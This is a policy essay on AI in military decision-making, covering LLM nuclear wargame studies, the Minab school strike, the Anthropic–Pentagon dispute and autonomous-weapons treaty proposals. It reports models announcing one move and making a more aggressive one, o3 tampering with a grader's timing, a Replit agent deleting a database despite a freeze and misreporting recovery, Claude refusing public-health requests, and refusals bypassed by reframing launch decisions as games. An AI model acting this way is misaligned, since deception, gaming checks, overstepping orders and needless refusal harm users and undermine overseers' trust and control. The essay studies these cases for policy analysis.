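In 2024, Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in a simulation with eight invented countries. In each run, copies of one model controlled all eight countries for 14 simulated days and chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a full nuclear attack. The researchers ran each of three scenarios ten times per model. According to Jensen and colleagues, most models escalated, suddenly and unpredictably, and some entered arms races that in rare cases ended in nuclear use. No people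 played the same game, so the results don't show whether human leaders would have been more careful.

The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared OpenAI models with their 214 experts by having the models play the same Taiwan wargame, which offered no nuclear options. The models broadly agreed with the experts but could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected the models' answers. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, which suggests that the models were poor stand-ins for particular people.

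Both studies used models that are now obsolete. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer ones: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They led two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

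| Share of sides that reached each level | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic nuclear strike or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The percentages are less precise than they look. Each model played 12 games against its rivals and both sides of one game against itself, so a single side is worth seven percentage points. A threat of a strategic strike also ranks above tactical use on Payne's scale, so the first row may include sides that only made threats. Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the simulation's random accidents turned its already extreme choices into something worse. (Some of the paper's footnotes describe these moves as deliberate.)

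In 95% of the games, both sides sent nuclear signals, such as alerts and displays of force. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions. Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions of some kind, but no model ever chose one, even when losing.

Claude's announcements also became unreliable as conflict rose from low to middle levels. Its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels, but at middle levels it did something more aggressive than it had announced 70% of the time. If a government relied on such a model to run its side of a hotline, the other side might soon stop believing its messages.

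In scenarios without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached the tactical nuclear level on only one of the six sides it played. It also lost all four of its games against other models in those scenarios, because they learned that they could safely push it. In scenarios with a deadline, it reached the tactical nuclear level every time. Payne cautions that other features of the deadline scenarios may explain part of the difference. Still, testing the model only without deadlines would have made it seem much safer than it was.

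The simulation also included accidents, which are relevant to mistaken strikes by weapons. It occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more severe one and told only that model. These accidents occurred in 86% of games. The opponent could not tell them from deliberate moves, and models sometimes tried to take advantage of the misunderstanding. GPT-5.2, for example, reasoned that its own accident had opened a "madman" window, because the other side might now think it unpredictable.

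### Asking the same question five times

Jensen and colleagues asked more models simpler questions. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The team varied which country the model was advising and, in the escalation scenarios, whether the text stressed a threat to the country's survival and raised the option of a nuclear strike. Eight American and Chinese models answered every version five times, producing about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force.

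The models were far more restrained here. Each recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. They recommended nuclear threats more often, in 8% to 22% of responses depending on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its responses, but it also recommended no escalation more often than any other model, 58% of the time. When asked whether a country should seek nuclear weapons, every model advised against it at least 99% of the time.

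The answers were not stable, however. All five agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of them, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models recommended nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, though some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine.

A commander who asks once won't notice such instability. If a model has a 20% chance of recommending a nuclear threat, a single answer will leave it out 80% of the time. The commander would have to ask 14 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

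The two 2026 studies seem to conflict because 32 of the 42 sides (76%) in Payne's games reached the tactical nuclear level. Some of the gap is due to the length of those games, which averaged nearly 16 turns and so gave each side repeated chances to use nuclear weapons. But if a model had an independent 2% chance of using them on each turn, only about 28% of sides would do so within 16 turns. The rest of the gap probably comes from the choice of models and the design of the game. Payne's models could win or lose, faced an opponent that kept escalating, and played leaders with set personalities, one of whom was described in the instructions as unpredictable.

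### From a simulation to a real chain of command

These experiments are most useful for showing models' tendencies and how easily they change. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models played a contest between two invented countries, only one of which had nuclear weapons. Several models refused to answer when asked simply whether to launch, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. Such refusals would be a weak safeguard, because military planners routinely describe decisions as exercises. Jensen and colleagues also report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

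The experiments can't show how a model would affect a real chain of command. Staff officers would give it classified reports rather than a short fictional scenario, and they would probably ask for summaries more often than for decisions. They could reject a reckless suggestion, or automation bias could lead them to accept one they would never have considered. Jensen and colleagues warn that a model with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the models they tested. Neither they nor Payne had people play the same scenarios, so the rates can't be compared with human ones.

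The most likely harm may also come from a much more routine error than a recommendation to launch. A model could cause a mistaken attack by leaving one warning out of a summary, and a game that tests which actions a model chooses would not reveal that error.

### Unexpected ways of doing a task

A general system can also do what its users ask by means they never intended. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, documented a clear civilian case in June 2025, when it asked OpenAI's model o3 to make a program faster. The model returned the correct answer that the grading software had already computed and interfered with how the software measured time, so it could earn an excellent score without making the program faster.

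A month later, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a user's live database, although the user had ordered a freeze on all changes. The agent then wrongly reported that the data could not be restored. The user's order was similar to an order to hold fire, and the agent was able to disobey it.

Even Anthropic and the Pentagon agree that language models can diverge from the goals of the people who trained them, and that the danger grows when the models act with little supervision. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the lawsuit between them, lists this risk among the undisputed facts.

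If commanders told a general-purpose drone to destroy as many enemy radars as it could, it might fly mock attacks on a nuclear missile base to make the crews there switch on more radars. Azerbaijan reportedly used a similar trick in 2020 when it sent old biplanes towards Armenian air defences, but people chose that trick and could consider what else it might provoke. A Harpy can't invent such a plan because it can only circle, detect radar signals and dive at their source.

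This is a strong argument for narrow limits on the weapon itself. Better recognition software wouldn't solve the problem, because the drone in the example already identifies every radar correctly. Limits on area and on the number of attacks would contain some of the damage, but a mock attack could alarm an opponent before the drone had fired at anything. No publicly documented case involves a general-purpose model doing this in a real weapon, so the argument relies on civilian examples.

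### Whether breadth brings better judgement

Supporters of general models reply that breadth also lets a system notice that something is wrong. Petrov doubted the Soviet alarm in 1983 because he knew things about nuclear war that the satellite's software didn't take into account. A model that can read doctrine, news reports and the laws of war might flag similar reasons for doubt, which a radar-homing munition has no way to represent.

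There is some evidence that general-purpose models can take political context into account in a crisis. Jensen and colleagues reviewed a sample of answers by hand and found that models considered each country's own policies. A quarter of the answers that advised China mentioned its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. In one of Payne's games, Claude recognised that both sides might be misreading defensive preparations as plans for a first strike and chose to de-escalate.

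But models don't always act in line with their own assessments. In another of Payne's games, Claude described an "extremely dangerous escalatory spiral" and then escalated massively. GPT-5.2 called one nuclear campaign "strictly limited to military targets", which sounds like a legal judgement, but the campaign still involved several nuclear strikes. METR found the same gap in civilian work, where o3 answered no when asked whether solutions like the one above matched what the user wanted.

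The evidence therefore supports using general models to flag possible mistakes more than it supports letting them approve attacks. Suppose a list of 1,000 targets contains 20 wrong ones. A model that flags half of the wrong targets and 5% of the correct ones would catch 10 mistakes and delay 49 legitimate strikes while somebody checked them. The delay is worthwhile whenever the strikes can wait. If the model could also add targets to the list, its errors would put new wrong targets on it.

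### Maven and the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. According to Just Security, the block also contained buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, which was a lawful target. A UN mission reported 157 dead, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* repeats Iranian state media's count of 168 children and 14 teachers.

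The evidence that the United States was responsible is strong. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images, verified videos and social media posts that a precision strike took place at about the same time as attacks on the naval base. A US official and another person familiar with the targeting told The Washington Post (2026) that the military's initial inquiry pointed to American forces. In September, experts commissioned by the UN's human rights body found "reasonable grounds" to believe the strike was a war crime (Associated Press, *UN-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes*, 2026).

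The US government has been much slower to explain itself. More than 120 days after the strike, the administration had not directly accepted blame, although the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit (Associated Press, 2026). Lawmakers demanded the Pentagon's findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026), but the Pentagon had still not published them in late October.

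Information about the causes therefore comes from leaks. According to The Decoder, the Los Angeles Times reported that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but that others missed the note and the military's systems didn't share information. Three sources told CNN that, for the sake of "expediency", officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-check old intelligence, even though the targeting platform displayed alerts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) retells a Bloomberg investigation into the Pentagon's unreleased review. It lists outdated intelligence and images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Erfan's newsletter is openly partisan, and its headline gives AI as the only cause, which the list doesn't support.

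AI's role is the most disputed part. The US military used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that helps officers find and choose targets. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site. But in March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blamed people. David Petraeus, a retired American general, has said he believes a human made the final decision.

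These accounts can all be true. Maven could have suggested the site because its data were old, and an officer could have approved it without checking. The March denials deserve less weight than the later reports because they came when the investigation had barely begun, but the later reports are also second-hand.

Claude's role is even less clear. According to The New York Times, it worked with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers and did not directly create targets. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. No public evidence shows that Claude was involved in choosing the school.

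If the figure of 1,000 is right, the system produced a target every 86 seconds. Twenty officers working around the clock could have spent 29 minutes on each. That might be enough time to look at a recent satellite image, but hardly enough to trace the source of every old record.

Semafor argues that a broader search could have prevented the strike, because a closer look at satellite images or an internet search might have revealed the school. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. This is fair evidence that a general model could have found it too, but weak evidence that one would have. A general model was already part of the system, and nobody has said publicly whether it had access to those listings or was asked to look.

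Better image recognition might not have helped either. At Minab, the military appears to have struck the building it intended to strike but been wrong about what the building was. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, first published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. Those figures are old and don't measure the kind of error that appears to have occurred at Minab.

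Two Tomahawk missiles hit the site, according to Erfan. The Tomahawk has one narrow task, which it apparently performed well. It could not detect that the building was now a school, and an even simpler missile would not have changed the outcome.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon broke with Anthropic, the developer of Claude, one day before the war began. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under a policy that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two.

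Amodei (2026) gave Anthropic's reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defence, but argued that today's most advanced models are too unreliable to run them and can't be relied on to exercise the judgement of trained soldiers. He argued that using the models this way would put American troops and civilians at risk. He also said that the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work with it on improving reliability.

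The Pentagon's main objection was to a private company setting the terms. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military did not want to develop weapons that operate without human involvement, according to DW. If that is accurate, the two sides disagreed more about who should decide on future weapons than about any weapon planned at the time.

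Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, also made a practical argument. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception, and he warned in a memo that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during an operation. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* supports the government and argues more generally that a supplier that can withhold or restrict a critical technology creates an operational risk, even if it doesn't intend sabotage.

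After Anthropic refused to give way, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon. Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, and courts have ruled differently on the two designations. On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one.

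Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and making military operations fail. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions is not the kind of risk the law covers (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, and Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

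The fear of a remote shutdown looks weak, because the district court found it undisputed that Anthropic can't access, alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The fear of built-in refusals is better founded. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix the problem. A similar refusal would be more serious during a missile attack than in office work, because people could die.

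Neither court decided whether language models are reliable enough to control weapons. But the case shows that a supplier can do little to enforce such a limit. Anthropic's restrictions existed only in the contract, and the company could not see how the Pentagon was using its model.

A general model can be narrow in the sense that it doesn't change through use, as with a deployed version of Claude. Anthropic has to train a new model to replace that version, and the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new model before approving it. A rule against weapons that learn in use would therefore not exclude a model like Claude, even though it can do thousands of tasks.

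Anthropic's restriction also covered only the last stage of an attack. Amodei's statement lists intelligence analysis and operational planning among the uses the company supported. Even if the Pentagon had accepted the restriction in full, Claude could still have helped build a list of targets that people then approved and ordinary missiles destroyed.

### What a limit on the weapon leaves untouched

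A strike can be a mistake because the target list is wrong or because the weapon hits something else. If 2% of the entries on a list are wrong and the weapon goes astray 1% of the time, independently, about 3% of strikes are mistaken:

*share of strikes that are mistaken = 1 − (1 − 0.02) × (1 − 0.01) ≈ 0.03*

A perfect weapon would reduce this only to 2%, and the total number of mistakes could still rise if an army could build target lists faster and so strike many more targets.

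Existing rules mostly cover the weapons used in a strike rather than the software that proposes targets. The US directive doesn't require senior review of a missile that a person aims at a chosen building, even if an AI model put the building on the target list. The ICRC's limit on target types wouldn't apply either, because it covers only weapons that select their own targets. An army that banned every autonomous weapon could still use a general-purpose model to propose a thousand targets a day.

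A limit on the weapon also doesn't affect the advice leaders receive after something goes wrong. If a narrow munition hit a neutral ship by mistake, a model might advise the ship's government to threaten nuclear retaliation. In Jensen and colleagues' tests, that recommendation could vary with the country asking or across five identical runs.

The more useful restrictions here apply to information and time. An army could require someone to re-check every target within a set number of days before a strike, and cap how many targets each officer approves in an hour. Warnings alone may not be enough. CNN's sources said the warnings at Minab were already on the screen, so the software would have to block an unverified target until a person had checked it.

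## Arms-control proposals that set capability limits

An army can adopt rules on re-checking targets by itself. A treaty has to work between rivals who don't trust each other, and most treaty proposals regulate the weapon rather than the planning behind a strike. Some limit how unpredictable a weapon may be or what it may attack, and others limit whether it can change in use or how small it may be. Three imaginary weapons help to show how much each proposal would restrict:

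- A radar-homing munition like the Harpy. It weighs 135 kilograms, attacks a short list of hostile radars, and has no camera or radio.
- An image-guided drone. It weighs 7 kilograms and uses a neural network to pick out tanks, and an operator can call off its attacks by radio.
- A drone run by a general-purpose model. It weighs 50 kilograms, the model chooses which military equipment to attack, and an operator can call it off. The model's software doesn't change in use.

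All three choose individual targets without human approval. The UN expert group's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), would count them as autonomous because its definition includes weapons whose target parameters a human has set.

### Limits on predictability and targets

The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* sets out the best-known proposal, a two-tier treaty. Countries would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that "target humans directly". For all other autonomous weapons, they would restrict the types of target, the area, duration and scale of use, and the situations in which armies may use them.

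The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people covers weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". This wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 mine ban treaty. The ban would apply to how a weapon is "designed or used", so a drone built to attack vehicles would violate it as soon as its crew loaded a target profile for people.

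The radar-homing munition would pass if its crew limited the search to a small area and a short time. The image-guided drone would pass the rule on people because its target profile represents tanks, even though tanks have crews. Whether the drone is predictable enough would depend on where the army used it and what the tests had shown.

A drone run by a general-purpose model would probably fail a predictability requirement. The ICRC argues that AI greatly increases unpredictability, especially if it is non-deterministic, meaning that the same input can produce different outputs. Engineers can make a model produce the same output for the same input, but no two battlefield scenes are identical, and a small difference could still change which target the model picks.

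The ICRC doesn't say how much unpredictability is too much. A weapon that fails often but only in fog is more predictable than one that fails rarely for unknown reasons, and negotiators would have to decide which of these to ban.

The UN draft took a similar approach in softer language. It would prohibit using autonomous weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as the laws of war require. Under the draft, states "should" also limit "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements". But, like the US directive, it set no maximum for area or duration.

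The draft also said that states should be able to deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" fit it with a mechanism such as self-destruct. Because of the "and/or", the radar-homing munition could comply without a radio. All three weapons could satisfy this draft, including the one run by a general-purpose model if its owner could show that its effects were predictable enough.

One line of the draft under negotiation restricted autonomous weapons to attacking "military objects", which would have ruled out the propane tanks at Zaporizhzhia as targets. Negotiators had removed the restriction by August 2026, when the ICRC asked them to restore it, this time limiting targets to military objectives by nature.

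### Limits on learning and termination

In a 2022 working paper, China proposed dividing autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon would have at least five features:

1. It carries enough explosive, or has some other means, to kill.
2. It works without human intervention or control for its whole mission.
3. Once it has started, there is "no way to terminate" it.
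4. It kills and maims regardless of conditions, situations and targets.
5. It learns from its surroundings and expands its own capabilities to a degree "exceeding human expectations".

A weapon apparently needs all five characteristics to be unacceptable, since lethality alone would rule out nearly every weapon. On that reading, the ban would cover almost nothing, and none of the three test weapons. The laws of war already forbid a weapon that attacks regardless of its target, and few commanders would want one that they could neither stop nor understand.

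China's proposal divides autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and humans must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time. The Harpy, a radar-homing munition, has no radio, so humans cannot suspend it after launch, but it does not meet the proposal's definition of an unacceptable weapon either. This gap matters in practice because China bought Harpys from Israel in the 1990s.

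The UN draft said states should ensure that a weapon's mission parameters "cannot significantly be modified by the system without human intervention", including through machine learning during use. This is more useful than a simple ban on learning because it limits what changes rather than how the change happens.

Suppose a crew tells a drone to search one valley for 20 minutes and attack only tanks. A drone that learns in flight might widen its target profile after seeing several tanks under nets, which both a ban on learning and the UN wording would prohibit. A drone run by a general-purpose model might receive a report that the tanks had moved and follow them into the next valley. A ban on learning would allow this because the drone's software had not changed, but the UN wording would prohibit it because the drone had changed its own search area.

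The word "significantly" allows harmless adjustments, such as adapting to fading light, but it also lets each state decide how much change is too much.

If 50 munitions learn separately while in use, they become 50 slightly different weapons that nobody has tested. If they share what they learn, one misleading example planted by an enemy could give them all the same fault. Engineers can get many of the benefits of learning by instead retraining the software between missions and testing it again.

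### Limits on size and payload

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has long warned that small anti-personnel drones could become weapons of mass destruction, because a few people could launch thousands of them. One remedy associated with Russell is to set a minimum size and explosive payload for autonomous weapons.

A minimum weight per weapon limits how many fit in one vehicle. A truck that can carry 3 tonnes could hold about 430 drones of 7 kilograms each, 60 of 50 kilograms, or 22 of 135 kilograms, ignoring launchers and packaging. Heavier weapons also tend to cost more, so an army would probably buy fewer.

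A 20-kilogram minimum would forbid the image-guided drone but permit the one run by a general-purpose model, so the rule has little to do with narrow capability. It limits scale, which rules on target types and learning do not address.

However, a minimum payload could make each mistake worse. A small drone that hits a neutral warship might break an antenna, but a heavier one might kill some of the crew. In a standoff at sea, a maximum payload might therefore be safer.

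### The 2019 roadmap

In 2019, Russell, Scharre, the roboticist Ronald Arkin and four other researchers published a roadmap for regulating autonomous weapons. They had disagreed publicly for years. Russell campaigned for a ban, while Arkin argued that robots might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do.

One proposal was a five-year, renewable moratorium on "anti-personnel lethal autonomous weapon systems". It would not cover weapons that attack equipment, so all three test weapons could stay in service. It would also exempt a weapon sent after a specific person a human had chosen, if the search was limited in time and area.

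Unlike most treaty proposals, the roadmap has a separate set of measures against unintended escalation. One, a "no-first-fire policy", would bar autonomous weapons from starting hostilities without explicit human authorisation. Others are reliable communications for recalling weapons, a promise not to jam a rival's recall signals, and ways to make patrols and exercises look different from attacks.

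The table shows how the main proposals would treat the three weapons.

| Proposal | Radar-homing munition | Image-guided drone | Drone run by a general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC's two tiers | Permitted, with limits on area and time | Permitted if predictable enough | Probably banned |
| UN draft of December 2025 | Permitted if it can self-destruct | Permitted if predictable enough | Permitted if predictable and unable to change its mission |
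| China's 2022 criteria | Neither banned nor "acceptable" | Permitted | Permitted |
| Ban on learning in use | Permitted | Permitted if frozen | Permitted if frozen |
| Minimum weight of 20 kilograms | Permitted | Banned | Permitted |
| 2019 moratorium | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted if it attacks only equipment |

Only the ICRC's proposal comes close to requiring narrow capability, and it does so indirectly, by demanding predictability.

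### Humanitarian aims and escalation aims

Most of these proposals are meant to protect people in war. The ICRC groups its concerns under humanitarian risks, legal challenges and an ethical dilemma, and escalation between states is not among them. A rule can therefore protect people well and still have little effect on whether a crisis escalates.

India's attacks on Pakistani radars in 2025 risked escalation even though they complied with the ICRC's proposed limit on targets, which allows only objects that are military by nature. A drone that hunts individual fighters in a civil war would break the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people but might never cause an international crisis.

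Suppose an army expects 100 mistaken attacks, 60 by anti-personnel drones and 40 by weapons aimed at ships, radars and vehicles. If each mistaken drone attack has a 1% chance of causing a serious international incident and each of the others has a 5% chance, the expected number of serious incidents is 0.6 plus 2, or 2.6. Banning anti-personnel drones would prevent 60% of the mistakes but only 23% of the serious incidents. These numbers are invented, and an anti-personnel drone on a tense border could be far more dangerous than the 1% figure implies.

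Limits on area and duration both protect civilians and reduce the risk of escalation, because they reduce the number of civilian objects and neutral ships that a weapon can reach. A no-first-fire rule mainly reduces the risk of escalation, and would do much less for civilians once a war had begun. In the hypothetical strait where one country's munitions attacked any radar that tracked its drones, the rule would have prevented the first strike.

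A no-first-fire rule must define "fire". If one side jams a drone or blinds its camera with a laser, the drone's owner may regard that as the first attack.

### What inspectors could check

An inspector with access to a weapon can weigh it, measure its warhead and fuel tank, count its munitions, and see which sensors and radios it carries. But the inspector can't tell by looking which targets its software accepts, when its timer runs out, or whether it requires human approval. Engineers can change all of these without altering the hardware.

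Inspectors can learn something about a weapon's targets from its sensors. A munition with only a radar receiver can't find a bus or a person that isn't transmitting, whatever software its owner installs. But its owner can add a neutral country's radar to the signal library without leaving a visible trace, so inspectors could confirm that the weapon targets radars but not which ones. They can learn less from a camera, because the same camera and computer could be used to find tanks or people.

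If negotiators want a limit that rivals can check, restricting a system's hardware is much better than restricting its software. For example, a ban on cameras is easier to check than a rule that cameras may recognise only tanks.

Cryptography could help inspectors verify software. A country could give them a digital fingerprint, a short string of characters calculated from the whole of its approved program. In practice, any change to the program changes the fingerprint, but the fingerprint doesn't reveal how the program works. Inspectors could then choose drones at random and check whether their software produces the same fingerprint.

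If a country had secretly altered 5% of a large drone fleet, checking 60 drones would give inspectors about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered drone. That assumes the alterations are present and detectable during the inspection. The country could install the approved software for the visit and replace it afterwards, or build a drone that reports the right fingerprint while running different software.

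The 2019 roadmap proposed building some limits into hardware for this reason. One idea is a firing circuit that connects to a remote human operator but not to the weapon's own control computer. The computer could fly the drone and suggest targets but couldn't fire. Requiring this circuit would rule out the radar-homing munition, the narrowest of the three, because that munition has no radio. The requirement would allow a drone run by a general-purpose model if a person approved each attack.

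The roadmap also suggested comparing the number of weapons with the number of people available to operate them. An army with 10,000 armed drones and 100 trained operators could hardly claim that a person would approve every strike in a major battle. The ratio is indirect evidence, but it is harder to fake than a software setting.

### What past limits achieved

The 1997 mine ban treaty bans mines that a person's presence sets off but allows mines designed for vehicles. It relies mostly on members' own reports and has no routine inspections. Its roughly 160 members have destroyed tens of millions of mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left because of the threat from Russia. A ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons could face the same pressure where a crisis is most likely.

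Treaties can set numerical limits. A 1996 agreement, for example, requires that no more than one in 1,000 remotely scattered anti-personnel mines still work as mines after 120 days. By the 3/*n* rule, showing a rate below that would take about 3,000 trials without a failure. The UN draft on autonomous weapons contains no such figure.

The ICRC's preferred example of early action is the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons. It is a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which the current talks take place. Countries agreed to it before armies had used such lasers widely, and the United States, Russia and China all joined. The protocol bans lasers designed to blind people permanently but allows lasers that measure distance, guide weapons or disable sensors.

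The ban on blinding laser weapons was easy to accept because armies could keep the lasers they valued most. It is a less encouraging precedent for autonomous weapons, which armies are already buying in large numbers, but it suggests that banning one harmful use of a technology is more likely to succeed than banning the technology itself.

The best precedent for reducing escalation risk is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Some of these missiles could reach their targets in around ten minutes, leaving leaders almost no time to check a warning. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 and inspected each other's sites for years.

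Even this physical threshold eventually led to a dispute. The United States accused Russia of testing a new missile beyond 500 kilometres, while Russia said its maximum range was 480. The United States left the treaty in 2019. The two governments would find it much harder to agree on whether a drone's mission had changed "significantly" than on how far a missile flies.

### Objections to binding rules

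The United States argued against a treaty in a working paper of 4 November 2026, quoted in Edwards (2026), *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*. It said that countries could adopt and update non-binding rules more quickly as technology changes, and proposed that the UN expert group spend five more years developing them.

The point about technology is reasonable, since a rule that limited only learning during use would already miss much of what a frozen general-purpose model can do. But five years is not quick, and treaties can put technical details in an annex that members can revise more easily than the main text.

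The United States also argued that a treaty would create separate legal regimes, because it would bind only the countries that ratified it. This is a strong objection to limits meant to reduce escalation risk. If Austria accepted a limit and the United States and Russia did not, a confrontation between American and Russian forces would be no safer. The objection is weaker for limits meant to protect civilians, since a country that gives up a weapon reduces harm in its own wars whatever others do.

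The United States added that nobody has established that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate, and that autonomy can reduce the risk to civilians. The two-tier proposal doesn't depend on autonomous weapons being inherently indiscriminate, because it would leave many of them legal. The ICRC replies that today's most technologically sophisticated conflicts have not produced better outcomes for civilians. That evidence is about whole wars, so it doesn't show whether autonomy makes a given strike more or less accurate.

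Russia holds that existing law is enough and, according to Jurist, has also argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Austria replied at a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that a multitude of national interpretations could undermine the law, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Relying on existing law also poses a problem for controlling escalation, because the laws of war mainly govern conduct once an armed conflict has begun and so offer little guidance on how a patrol drone should behave in a standoff.

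### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Negotiators weakened the text before the November conference began. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, reported that some participants wanted to restore earlier language on predictability, traceability and reliability before the expert group's March 2026 session. The draft that the ICRC examined in August included those requirements. On the last day of the September session, American and Russian diplomats pushed through changes that removed the requirement for weapons to be predictable and reliable.

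During UN talks on controlling AI weapons, the United States and Russia also removed wording on ethics and on human review of targets selected by AI. This account comes from a Washington Post investigation, which Tan (2026) summarised for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*. The two countries each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes.

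The 128 parties to the CCW adopted the result by consensus on 4 September. The chair called it monumental. Austria said that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed.

In November, the parties met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating one. It counted about a dozen opponents, including the United States, Russia and Israel.

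Under the CCW's consensus rule, a single state can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how a plan to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 was weakened over a week. By about 2 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, it had become a plan to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

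Løvold openly favours a treaty, but other reports agree on the outcome. The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and the parties will then decide whether it should be binding. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a government release in which Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this "a significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

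Supporters of a treaty could also use Article 8 of the CCW, which allows a majority of its 128 parties, or 65, to call a conference on a new protocol. By August, 66 parties had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). Some of them might not request a conference, however. Even if one were held, a single opponent might still block the result, because states adopted the original convention by consensus.

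They could also negotiate outside the CCW, as governments did in the 1990s for the mine ban treaty. That would remove the Russian and American vetoes, but neither country would have to join the resulting treaty.

### What the United States and China have put in writing

China would give up little under the criteria it set out in 2022, so it has more to gain than Russia does from a treaty on its own terms. At the September meeting, it supported developing new rules within the CCW by consensus. That month, after a summit between President Trump and President Xi, the US government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, Axios reported.

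The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that neither government put that agreement in a written statement after the talks. In its account, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" but did not explain what this means for weapons. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

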